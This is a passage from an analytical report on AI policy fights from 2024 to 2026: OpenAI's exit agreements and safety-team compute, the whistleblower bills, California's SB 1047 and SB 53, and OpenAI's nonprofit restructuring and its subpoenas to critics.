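The contract also violated a norm that both camps shared, which met Zingales's condition for press coverage to work. An engineer at a start-up who thought fears of extinction were silly could still imagine losing her own shares. Hardly anyone in Mowshowitz's long collection of reactions defended the exit terms on their merits, although he chose the posts and sympathizes with the safety camp. Leike's thread, by contrast, divided people along the usual lines. A prominent accelerationist account joked that OpenAI had gone "all-in on e/acc". Yann LeCun replied that controlling a system smarter than a house cat was not urgent, because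 nobody yet had a hint of how to design one.

The power to take back vested equity was also easier for OpenAI to give up than the computing power Leike wanted, which product teams wanted too. OpenAI said it had never used that power, and a court might not have upheld it. A California employment lawyer told Vox that the threat was "egregious and unusual". OpenAI did lose its hold over what former staff said, but by then keeping the clause might have done more damage than their criticism.

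Altman's claim that a fix was already under way deserves some weight, because Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the company had noticed the provision about a month earlier, roughly when Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI might have changed the paperwork for future leavers without publicity, but it seems much less likely that it would have released the people who had already signed. On Friday, Piper asked whether OpenAI would hold them to their agreements, and a spokesperson referred her to an existing statement that didn't answer the question. On Saturday, Altman offered to help people individually. OpenAI issued the general release only after Vox had the documents.

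Current employees probably had more influence than strangers on X. Piper's reporting had turned a quarrel between OpenAI and a few departing employees into one that affected the whole staff, since all of them would leave some day. Vox's sources described a firestorm inside the company, and the staff had shown in November that they had power when they acted together. Engineers on X helped by confirming the story and rebutting the defence that such terms were normal, but without the leaked documents, Altman's first offer might have ended the matter.

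The release seems to have made a real difference, since within a year a group of former employees, including Markov, had criticised the company openly in court. But it was incomplete. Vox noted that OpenAI had not promised to let its critics take part in future equity sales. A spokesperson said only that former employees had been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change. Outsiders also can't tell how many people had mutual agreements, because those people may still be unable to mention them.

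Few former employees had criticised OpenAI before May 2024, and the discovery of the agreements made their silence harder to interpret. If contented and worried leavers all sign the same promise not to criticise the company, their silence is not evidence of whether they had complaints. Until then, it had looked like mild evidence that they had little to criticise. Polite farewells such as Sutskever's are hard to interpret for the same reason, although nobody has shown that a contract influenced what he wrote.

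### What became of the safety team

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means processing capacity, mostly on specialised chips. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it in the fourth year.

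The team's share of OpenAI's compute might also have been small. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, used 100 in the following year and doubled its use every year after that, it would use 1,500 units over four years. The team's 20 units would be 1.3% of that total.

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised amount. It got a much smaller share of the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between budgets. Five of the sources said the problem got worse after the board crisis. Sutskever never came back to work after Altman's return, so the team lost the one member with enough standing to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage existed from the start. If the five are right, part of what Leike complained about resulted from the old board's defeat.

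Altman's first reply to Leike was a gracious one: "He's right we have a lot more to do." He and Brockman then posted a longer statement, saying OpenAI would test its models rigorously and delay releases if necessary. They didn't mention the 20%. They also didn't say whether the old team's resources would go to some new effort, a question Timothy Lee, a journalist who isn't worried about extinction, had asked.

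OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members to other research groups, and co-founder John Schulman took over Leike's responsibilities without a dedicated team. According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, the company defended the change by saying it had brought these researchers into its wider research arm. That could work, because people who sit beside the engineers training a model may influence it more than a separate group can. But it also makes it harder to tell how much safety research anyone is doing. By August, nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left, according to a former researcher quoted by Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI*.

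Leike's posts drew millions of views, OpenAI's chief executive admitted he was right, and six anonymous sources later supported him. The chief executive's concession was symbolic, however, and none of this restored the team or got it the compute.

### From the exit agreements to whistleblower law

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and most of what worried the signatories was legal.

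This was a harder demand than the one OpenAI had met in May. A company can let people criticise it and still forbid them to reveal what they know. Kokotajlo, for example, had kept his right to criticise OpenAI but still owed it confidentiality. Companies also have good reasons for secrecy, and many people in the safety camp want AI developers to guard their technology more closely so that criminals and hostile states can't steal it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the letter's signatories for giving so few details, but confidentiality may have legally prevented them from giving some of the missing ones.

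Lawmakers took up the complaint in May 2025, when three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect staff who report security vulnerabilities in AI systems as well as violations of the law. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, they could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own manager, and anyone punished for it could get their job back with double the lost pay. By that description, the bill would do little for someone who, like Leike, took a complaint to X.

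The office of Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's lead sponsor, justifies the bill partly by citing AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements. The May 2024 controversy seems to have supplied some of the argument for it. But Grassley has promoted whistleblower laws for decades and might have supported the bill without the controversy. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote in support of the bill, but by June 2026 it was still in the committee it was sent to on the day it was introduced.

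California moved faster. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, named whistleblower protection as a key way to make AI companies more transparent. The state included such protection in SB 53, the AI safety law it passed that autumn. In October 2026, as a film about the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen opened in cinemas, three House members proposed a broader bill to protect whistleblowers at any company that the Federal Trade Commission oversees (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026).

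Ending the exit clause did not protect people who still worked at OpenAI. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to strengthen the current proposals, point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. The terms disputed in May 2024 were in a contract that a reporter could publish, but employers rarely write down their reasons for firing someone so clearly.

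## California's two AI safety bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two bills meant to stop the most powerful AI models from causing catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. The state Senate's final votes on the bills were similar, 30 to 9 for SB 1047, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and 29 to 8 for SB 53, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. SB 53 required much less of AI companies than SB 1047, and engineers and investors argued about it much less, so it is hard to tell how much each difference affected Newsom's decision.

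### What each bill required

Both bills identified the largest models by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if that training had also cost more than $100 million. Before training the model, the developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that explained how the company would test for "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage, or mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

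SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish what they do about catastrophic risk and report what goes wrong. The table compares SB 1047 as it reached Newsom with the enacted text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Anyone training a model above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
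| Safety plan | Write it, publish it, follow it | Write it, publish it, follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
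| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

For a model with $500 million of training compute, the largest fine under SB 1047 would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. California could have imposed those fines only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under SB 53, the state can fine a large company for failing to publish a required document, even if nobody gets hurt. Both bills included protections for whistleblowers.

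### The argument of 2024

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. On 20 May he published a letter responding to what he called "a flurry of posts on social media" (Wiener, 2024), some thoughtful and others inflammatory. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 the next day, but the hostility online then grew much worse, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024).

Two investment firms led the opposition to the bill. Y Combinator, which funds and trains new start-ups, organised a letter from dozens of founders. Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, campaigned through letters and its podcast. It had more than $35 billion in committed capital and had invested in nearly 100 AI companies. The firms argued that the bill would cripple the industry because of imaginary dangers, and that legislators should instead punish people who misuse AI. Wiener and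 the AI safety groups behind the bill replied that the dangers were serious and the bill's requirements were light. Large companies had already promised the White House that they would test their models, but Wiener wanted a law because promises can lapse when leaders change or competition increases. He told Fortune (2024) that he hadn't appreciated "how toxic the division is".

Support for SB 1047 and opposition to it both crossed party lines. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House and a San Francisco Democrat like Wiener, opposed the bill. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, objected in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that it focused on "hypothetical risks rather than demonstrable risks". Andreessen and Elon Musk had both endorsed Donald Trump that July, but Andreessen opposed the bill and Musk supported it. In the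 state Assembly, Republicans Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis were among the 48 members who voted for it, according to the roll call on FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

AI researchers and companies also split over SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, but Hinton and Bengio endorsed the bill and LeCun attacked it. In a letter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Wiener that federal policy would be better than "a patchwork of state laws". Anthropic gave the bill lukewarm support after Wiener amended it, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

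### Would developers have gone to jail?

The founders warned in their letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The California Legislature's draft at that point required a senior officer to certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury. But Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) points out that perjury in California means wilfully stating something you know to be false. Someone who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would therefore not have committed a crime.

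Andreessen Horowitz had described the risk more accurately in the introduction to a podcast interview, writing that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the new regulator could send a developer to jail. The founders' version didn't mention misrepresentation, which made the risk much more frightening to an honest engineer.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) also made a better argument, in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. The firm accepted that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but objected that officers would have to swear to things nobody can measure, such as the risk that a safety protocol might fail. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates of little use. Wiener removed the perjury clause two weeks later. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the amended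 bill created no new criminal liability. The text that passed supports this, since it provides only for civil penalties.

### Would it have banned open models?

Anyone can download an open model and modify it. Opponents of SB 1047, including Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, argued that its shutdown requirement amounted to a ban on open models, since a developer can't switch off a model running on other people's computers.

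The text was unclear for part of the summer. In June Wiener limited the requirement to modified or copied versions "controlled by a developer", but another clause still applied it to "a covered model" without that limit. He added the limit there in August. After that, nobody could reasonably read the requirement as covering a model its developer no longer controlled.

A weaker version of the complaint remained true, because developers still had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, including ones caused by copies that other people had modified. Brookings noted that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon once its safeguards were gone, a jury might well decide that releasing it was careless. Lofgren predicted that large developers would respond by no longer sharing their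 models, which smaller companies depended on. SB 1047 would probably have discouraged the open release of some very capable models, though according to Wiener (2024), no publicly available model at the time had used enough computing power to fall under it.

### Would it have hit start-ups and driven them away?

Opponents initially had some reason to worry about start-ups, because the original bill defined covered models by computing power alone. As computing got cheaper, a small company might eventually have crossed the threshold. Wiener then added the $100 million minimum training cost, which would rise only with inflation. Andreessen Horowitz replied that many AI start-ups had raised well over $100 million. But the minimum applied to money spent on training one model, not to total funds raised, and the few start-ups that spent that much would hardly have been small businesses.

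The firm also misread a clause. It wrote that at least three existing models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, exceeded a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That threshold applied to fine-tuning, or further training, of a model the bill already covered. The three models had used that much computing power in total, and none was a fine-tuned version of a covered model. The firm was right that the bill then set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, but Wiener added a $10 million minimum in August.

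The claim that companies would leave California depended on whether leaving would exempt them from the law. Y Combinator said it would, but Wiener said the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz correctly answered that the bill contained no such rule. The definition of "developer" in the final text doesn't mention California, so a court might have applied the law to developers everywhere or limited it to conduct within the state. The firm's lawyers made the conflicting arguments that the bill unconstitutionally burdened commerce in other states and that companies could escape it by moving to one.

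The California Chamber of Commerce's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) publicised a consultancy's prediction that SB 1047 would cause substantial parts of the state's AI industry to close or move. The prediction could not be tested because the governor vetoed the bill.

### Were the duties light?

Wiener called SB 1047 "light touch". He was right that it required no licence and that large companies had already promised to test their models. But the bill added penalties of up to 30% of a model's training compute cost, which those companies had not agreed to. In July he also told the two investment firms that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". According to Brookings, the bill at that time let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. His statement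 became roughly accurate only in August, when he narrowed the bill.

He made that change at Anthropic's request, and Brookings judged that it was the most significant amendment and that it greatly reduced the bill's protection. The change that answered the claim about jail may have made little difference, since prosecutors rarely charge anyone with perjury. That claim reached far more people, but the larger concession went to a single company that said it might support the bill.

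The amendments did not win over the bill's main opponents. From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, complained that Wiener had abolished the proposed regulator in name only. The complaint was partly fair, because an existing state agency took over the regulator's most important tasks, and the amended bill kept the regulator's board and added members. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies told legislators in a *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. On 12 September, four weeks after the perjury clause was removed, the National Venture Capital Association (2024) asked Newsom for a veto. Fear of prison may have helped recruit founders to the campaign, but it can't have been the main objection of the organisations that ran it.

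### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He added that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not it was used in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He didn't mention prison, open models or companies leaving the state.

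These points resemble the more technical arguments of the bill's opponents. Y Combinator had questioned whether computing power was a good measure of risk, and Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the bill regulated developers before their products reached consumers. Newsom also shared Lofgren's preference for "demonstrable risks". But he rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve, and he disagreed with OpenAI and the Chamber when he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. At least one of the popular claims had also reached him. At a Salesforce conference earlier that month, he had worried aloud about a chilling effect on open-source developers.

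Newsom's main reason for vetoing SB 1047 is hard to take entirely at face value. He said the bill covered too few models, although most opponents said it covered too many developers. A law based on his reasoning would have covered the small companies that investors said they were protecting. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, used the same computing threshold and added a revenue threshold that left even fewer developers with the main duties. He may have thought that a crude threshold was acceptable for reporting rules but not for liability. His reason also let him veto a safety bill for not being protective enough, which was convenient for a governor who didn't want to look as if he had given in to the industry.

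The public argument may have turned some legislators against SB 1047. The number of senators voting against it rose from one in May to nine in August, even though Wiener had weakened the bill. It still passed both chambers easily, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and the bill had won only 48 of the 54 votes needed in the Assembly. Its opponents therefore needed to persuade only Newsom.

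Newsom had his own reasons to side with them. He opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Many people expected him to run for president, and Pelosi was one of the most powerful figures in his party. He had also signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days, so a veto wouldn't make him look opposed to regulation. Pelosi's public opposition, the industry's lobbying and the campaign against the bill on X all favored a veto, and no public record shows how he weighed them. But the online campaign made it easier for prominent Democrats to oppose a Democratic safety bill, since they could say they were defending researchers and small companies.

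### What changed in 2025

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked three academics to lead a study of how California should govern the most powerful models. One was Li, who had been among SB 1047's best-known critics, so the results were harder for other critics to dismiss. Bommasani and colleagues published the final report in June 2025. They took no position on any particular bill but recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which companies would publish more about their safety practices, report serious incidents and let outsiders check their claims.

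The report also addressed two of Newsom's objections. He had asked for evidence, and the report argued that evidence can include modelling and historical comparison as well as harm that has already happened. It said that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it could cause extensive harm. It also listed findings since the veto, such as that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. In response to his complaint about size, it concluded that thresholds are "often imperfect but necessary" and that policymakers should be able to update them.

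Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the report's first draft appeared. The bill's final version cites the report and copies one of its principles almost word for word into the opening findings. Vetoing the bill would have meant rejecting language from Newsom's own experts. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) describes the report as a "roadmap" for regulation and the bill as building on it.

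However, the law is narrower than the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which treated outside evaluation as one of the main ways to verify companies' claims. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The signed law only requires large companies to describe how they use outside assessors. By autumn 2026, the idea had returned in the California auditing bill that OpenAI endorsed.

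Large companies could easily accept SB 53. The legislature noted in the law that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. But OpenAI wrote to Newsom that AI companies should have to follow only federal standards, and Andreessen Horowitz suggested in a blog post that some California bills might violate the constitutional limits on state interference with interstate commerce. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* reports both objections and suggests that SB 53 was more popular than SB 1047 partly because it didn't make companies liable for harm. When Newsom signed SB 53, he partly answered OpenAI's objection by pointing to a clause that lets companies meet the incident-reporting rules by following equivalent federal ones.

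The online argument over SB 53 was quieter, largely because Wiener had left out a perjury clause and a shutdown requirement, which opponents could have used to frighten founders. Start-ups with no revenue also had little reason to read the bill. Investors still cared about regulation. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new political group with more than $100 million to spend on elections.

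The public argument over SB 1047 in 2024 may have affected SB 53 more than it affected the veto, because it showed Wiener which clauses were easiest to attack. But he would probably have proposed a less demanding bill anyway, since the governor who vetoed SB 1047 was still in office.

Newsom's position had also changed. In 2024 he could point to work by the federal AI Safety Institute as a reason to wait. By September 2025 President Trump had rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and Congress had passed nothing to replace it. The Office of the Governor of California said in its press release *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law filled a gap left by the federal government's failure to act. Signing it let a leading Democrat contrast himself with Trump while placing little burden on the industry. He could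 also present himself as working with AI companies without "submitting to industry", a phrase quoted by Gutierrez in *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*.

SB 53's lighter duties and Newsom's changed interests seem enough to explain why he signed it, without any change in opinion among engineers and investors. The legislature's votes fit this explanation, since about as many senators supported SB 53 as the stricter SB 1047. The difference between the bills therefore mattered most to the governor and the companies he was worried about losing.

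### Did Anthropic want the law for its own benefit?

Two weeks after the signing, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that some fear was an appropriate response to AI systems that even their makers didn't fully understand. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X on 14 October 2025. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry or company gets the rules written to suit itself, often at the expense of smaller rivals. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for most of the new state regulation, which he said was hurting start-ups.

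Clark said he found the accusation perplexing, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, publicly defended Anthropic. A week later, Amodei responded in a statement that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main requirements. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that Anthropic would prefer a national standard.

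The text of SB 53 supports Amodei on start-ups. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must publish basic information and report serious incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers. Sacks also overstated Anthropic's influence on other states. Bommasani and colleagues counted hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures in 2024, and their examples include laws on chatbots that don't identify themselves and on discrimination by algorithms, which have little to do with Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe.

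Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is harder to interpret. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the 2024 bill, although Andreessen Horowitz had argued that it would handicap entrepreneurs "to the benefit of big tech". If the bill had favored large companies, they would have had good reason to support it. Anthropic used its influence to weaken the bill's enforcement, which would have been an odd way to burden its rivals. But a company that already does most of what a law requires can support that law with little extra effort and look responsible for doing so. Anthropic had published a safety framework before SB 53 made one compulsory, so the law required little new work from it. It would have had this advantage whether or not its fears about AI were sincere.

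Sacks made his accusation too late to affect SB 53, but it was useful in the campaign for federal rules that would override state ones. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. His administration had supported blocking such laws months before Clark published his essay, so the quarrel probably gave it another argument for a policy it had already chosen.

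## OpenAI's plan to leave nonprofit control, 2024 to 2026

While California's legislators worked on SB 53, OpenAI was trying to get the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, to accept a change in who controlled it. In December 2024 it proposed to remove its business from the control of the nonprofit whose directors had dismissed Altman a year earlier. It dropped the most disputed part of the plan in May 2025, and that October it completed a different restructuring on terms it had settled with Jennings and Bonta. Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift toward profit lasted until May 2026, when a jury decided that he had sued too late.

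### The old structure and the December plan

OpenAI had raised about $137 million in cash donations before it concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power it needed. In 2019 it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn profits up to a cap, and the nonprofit would receive the rest. For example, if an investor put in $10 million under a cap of 20 times the investment and the stake earned $1 billion, the investor would keep $200 million and the nonprofit would get $800 million.

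The nonprofit's directors had a legal duty to put its mission before profit, and the nonprofit would govern any AGI the company built. OpenAI had also promised in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and to start helping it. Altman had described most of these safeguards to Congress in May 2023 as ways to keep OpenAI focused on its mission.

In a post on 27 December, OpenAI (2024) said it wanted to change its structure because it needed more capital than it had imagined, and investors at that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Under the plan, a new public benefit corporation would run the business. The nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in health care, education and science.

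Former staff objected almost at once. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, warned of "red flags", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He feared that a rich nonprofit on the side would leave the corporation free to become a "normal company". Delaware Attorney General Jennings had already opened a review on 9 October, after news that OpenAI planned to convert, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

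### Theft or necessity

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, made the most memorable accusation. His 2024 lawsuit alleged, in Semafor's summary, that Altman "stole a charity". Some people who disliked Musk's other lawsuits agreed with him on this point. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*, called the conversion "one of the greatest thefts in human history" because he expected the nonprofit to lose most of its control and financial stake.

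Altman testified in 2026 that only a for-profit structure could have raised enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, and that he found the accusation of theft difficult "to even wrap my head around", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

The argument from necessity combined two things that might put investors off, the cap on their profits and the nonprofit's control. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would remove the caps but leave the nonprofit in control, and Altman said the Japanese investment company SoftBank still intended to invest up to $30 billion (The Decoder, *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control*, 2025). He said the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us" (quoted in PYMNTS, *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*). Investors may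 well have needed ordinary shares, but they evidently didn't need the nonprofit to give up all control.

Musk's involvement complicated the theft frame. He owned a competing AI company, xAI, and in February 2025 he had bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March to block the conversion while his case was pending, she pointed to evidence that he had once considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. She called it "a toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, but thought the public interest probably justified an early trial.

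### The case the critics put to the attorneys general

Other critics made a legal argument that didn't depend on Musk's motives. On 9 April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Two days later, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Musk's case, the filing in which Todor Markov accused Altman of lying about the exit agreements. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025) quotes their argument that ending the nonprofit's control would "fundamentally violate its mission". As former insiders, they could also say that OpenAI's executives had repeatedly told them how important the structure was and had used it to recruit people, according to The Star's *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025).

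Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), published on 23 April, gave the fullest version of the argument. More than 30 people and groups signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, several law professors, at least nine former OpenAI employees, and Luigi Zingales, who had studied how press coverage changed the behaviour of Russian companies.

The signatories based their argument on OpenAI's legal purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. Building AGI is only one way to pursue that purpose, so they argued that a competitive advantage over other companies could not by itself justify the change. They said a good price for the nonprofit's control could not justify it by itself either. They compared the plan to a nonprofit for nuclear safety selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. They also quoted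 Altman throughout, including his 2017 remark that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".

Their most practical point was that the attorneys general, Jennings and Bonta, could supervise OpenAI's business because a charity controlled it, and would lose most of that power if the charity gave up control. Only shareholders would then be able to sue the new corporation's directors for neglecting its public purpose. This argument was a realignment in Kaplan's sense, since an official with no opinion about extinction could accept it. It also gave both officials their own reason to resist the plan.

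Musk had less success with Bonta's office, which in April rejected his application to become a relator, a private person whom the attorney general allows to sue on the state's behalf.

### Why OpenAI changed the plan

On 5 May, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, wrote that the board had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general. Several facts make it unlikely that the open letter, which had appeared twelve days earlier, was the main cause of the decision.

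Jennings had been reviewing the plan for almost seven months by then, and her office credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Taylor's civic leaders may have included people OpenAI had chosen to consult, since it had appointed a commission of nonprofit advisers in April. OpenAI also had a reason to protect itself from Musk's bid. In February, two months before the letter, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, a version of the concession that could help it fend off the bid, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

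The critics had more influence on the details that followed. On 12 May, Not For Private Gain (2025) warned the attorneys general that "control" might mean very little. A shareholder who elects a company's directors doesn't manage the company, and the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance its mission against shareholders' interests. A director chosen by the nonprofit might therefore feel legally bound to put profit first. The coalition asked for a clause making the mission the directors' primary duty, and for either a power to dismiss them or another means of enforcement. The final terms included versions of the clause and the power to dismiss directors. Jennings says she had cared about the mission's primacy and the nonprofit's control from the start, but she didn't specify in her announcement which clauses she had requested before May.

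### A rival's harassment and the subpoenas

OpenAI's lawyers answered the April petition on 15 May with the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which told Bonta it was "just not true" that the company proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Their denial was accurate by then, but the petitioners had been describing the December plan. The lawyers also accused Musk of using X for "a campaign of harassment and misinformation", and wrote that the petitioners' legal positions echoed those of competitors who stood to gain from OpenAI's downfall.

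The accusation has some force against Musk but is weak against everyone else, because an argument can be correct even if a competitor profits from it. OpenAI went further and looked for evidence that Musk was behind its critics. It sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

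OpenAI sent one subpoena to Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees that had worked on SB 53, California's AI safety bill, and had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy delivered another to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin withheld the details until Newsom had signed SB 53 because he didn't want the bill to become a story about a fight with OpenAI. His thread on X on 10 October went viral (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). He wrote that OpenAI had used its case against Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics, and that Musk had never funded Encode.

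Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI that subpoenas were routine and that Encode's support for Musk raised "legitimate questions about what is going on". He then published the list of demands, which helped Calvin's case more than his own. Several concerned Musk, but one covered every document about SB 53, and another covered every document about OpenAI's governance, whether or not it involved Musk. Kwon said lawyers normally start with broad wording and narrow it through negotiation.

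Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had worked on the open letter, accepted that OpenAI could seek evidence of harassment by Musk because it had filed a counterclaim over it. But of the four subpoenaed groups he knew of, only Encode had filed a brief in the case. All four had campaigned against the restructuring. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, one of the other three, said he would gladly have answered "man I wish" if asked about Musk's money.

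Some of the unease came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, acknowledged on X that he might be risking his whole career and wrote that "this doesn't seem great". He warned against OpenAI becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one" and recalled how quickly it had corrected the exit agreements in 2024. Achiam was unusual in voicing his concerns publicly. Steven Adler, the former safety researcher, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about the subpoenas.

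OpenAI did not apologise this time. The exit agreements had threatened every employee's shares, whereas the subpoenas threatened outsiders. Withdrawing the subpoenas might also have weakened OpenAI's position against Musk, and by October the period for gathering evidence had closed anyway. Encode had refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied to Encode's objection. The subpoenas probably harmed the critics mainly through lost time, worry and legal fees, which matter a great deal to an organisation with three employees.

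### What the critics won and lost

OpenAI formally notified Bonta's office of the final restructuring on 10 and 13 October, as the argument about the subpoenas was spreading. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which the two sides signed on 27 October, contains nothing about how OpenAI treats its critics. The table compares the terms with what came before and mostly follows Not For Private Gain's analysis.

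| | From 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit manages it | The new corporation's own board | The corporation's board, which the nonprofit appoints |
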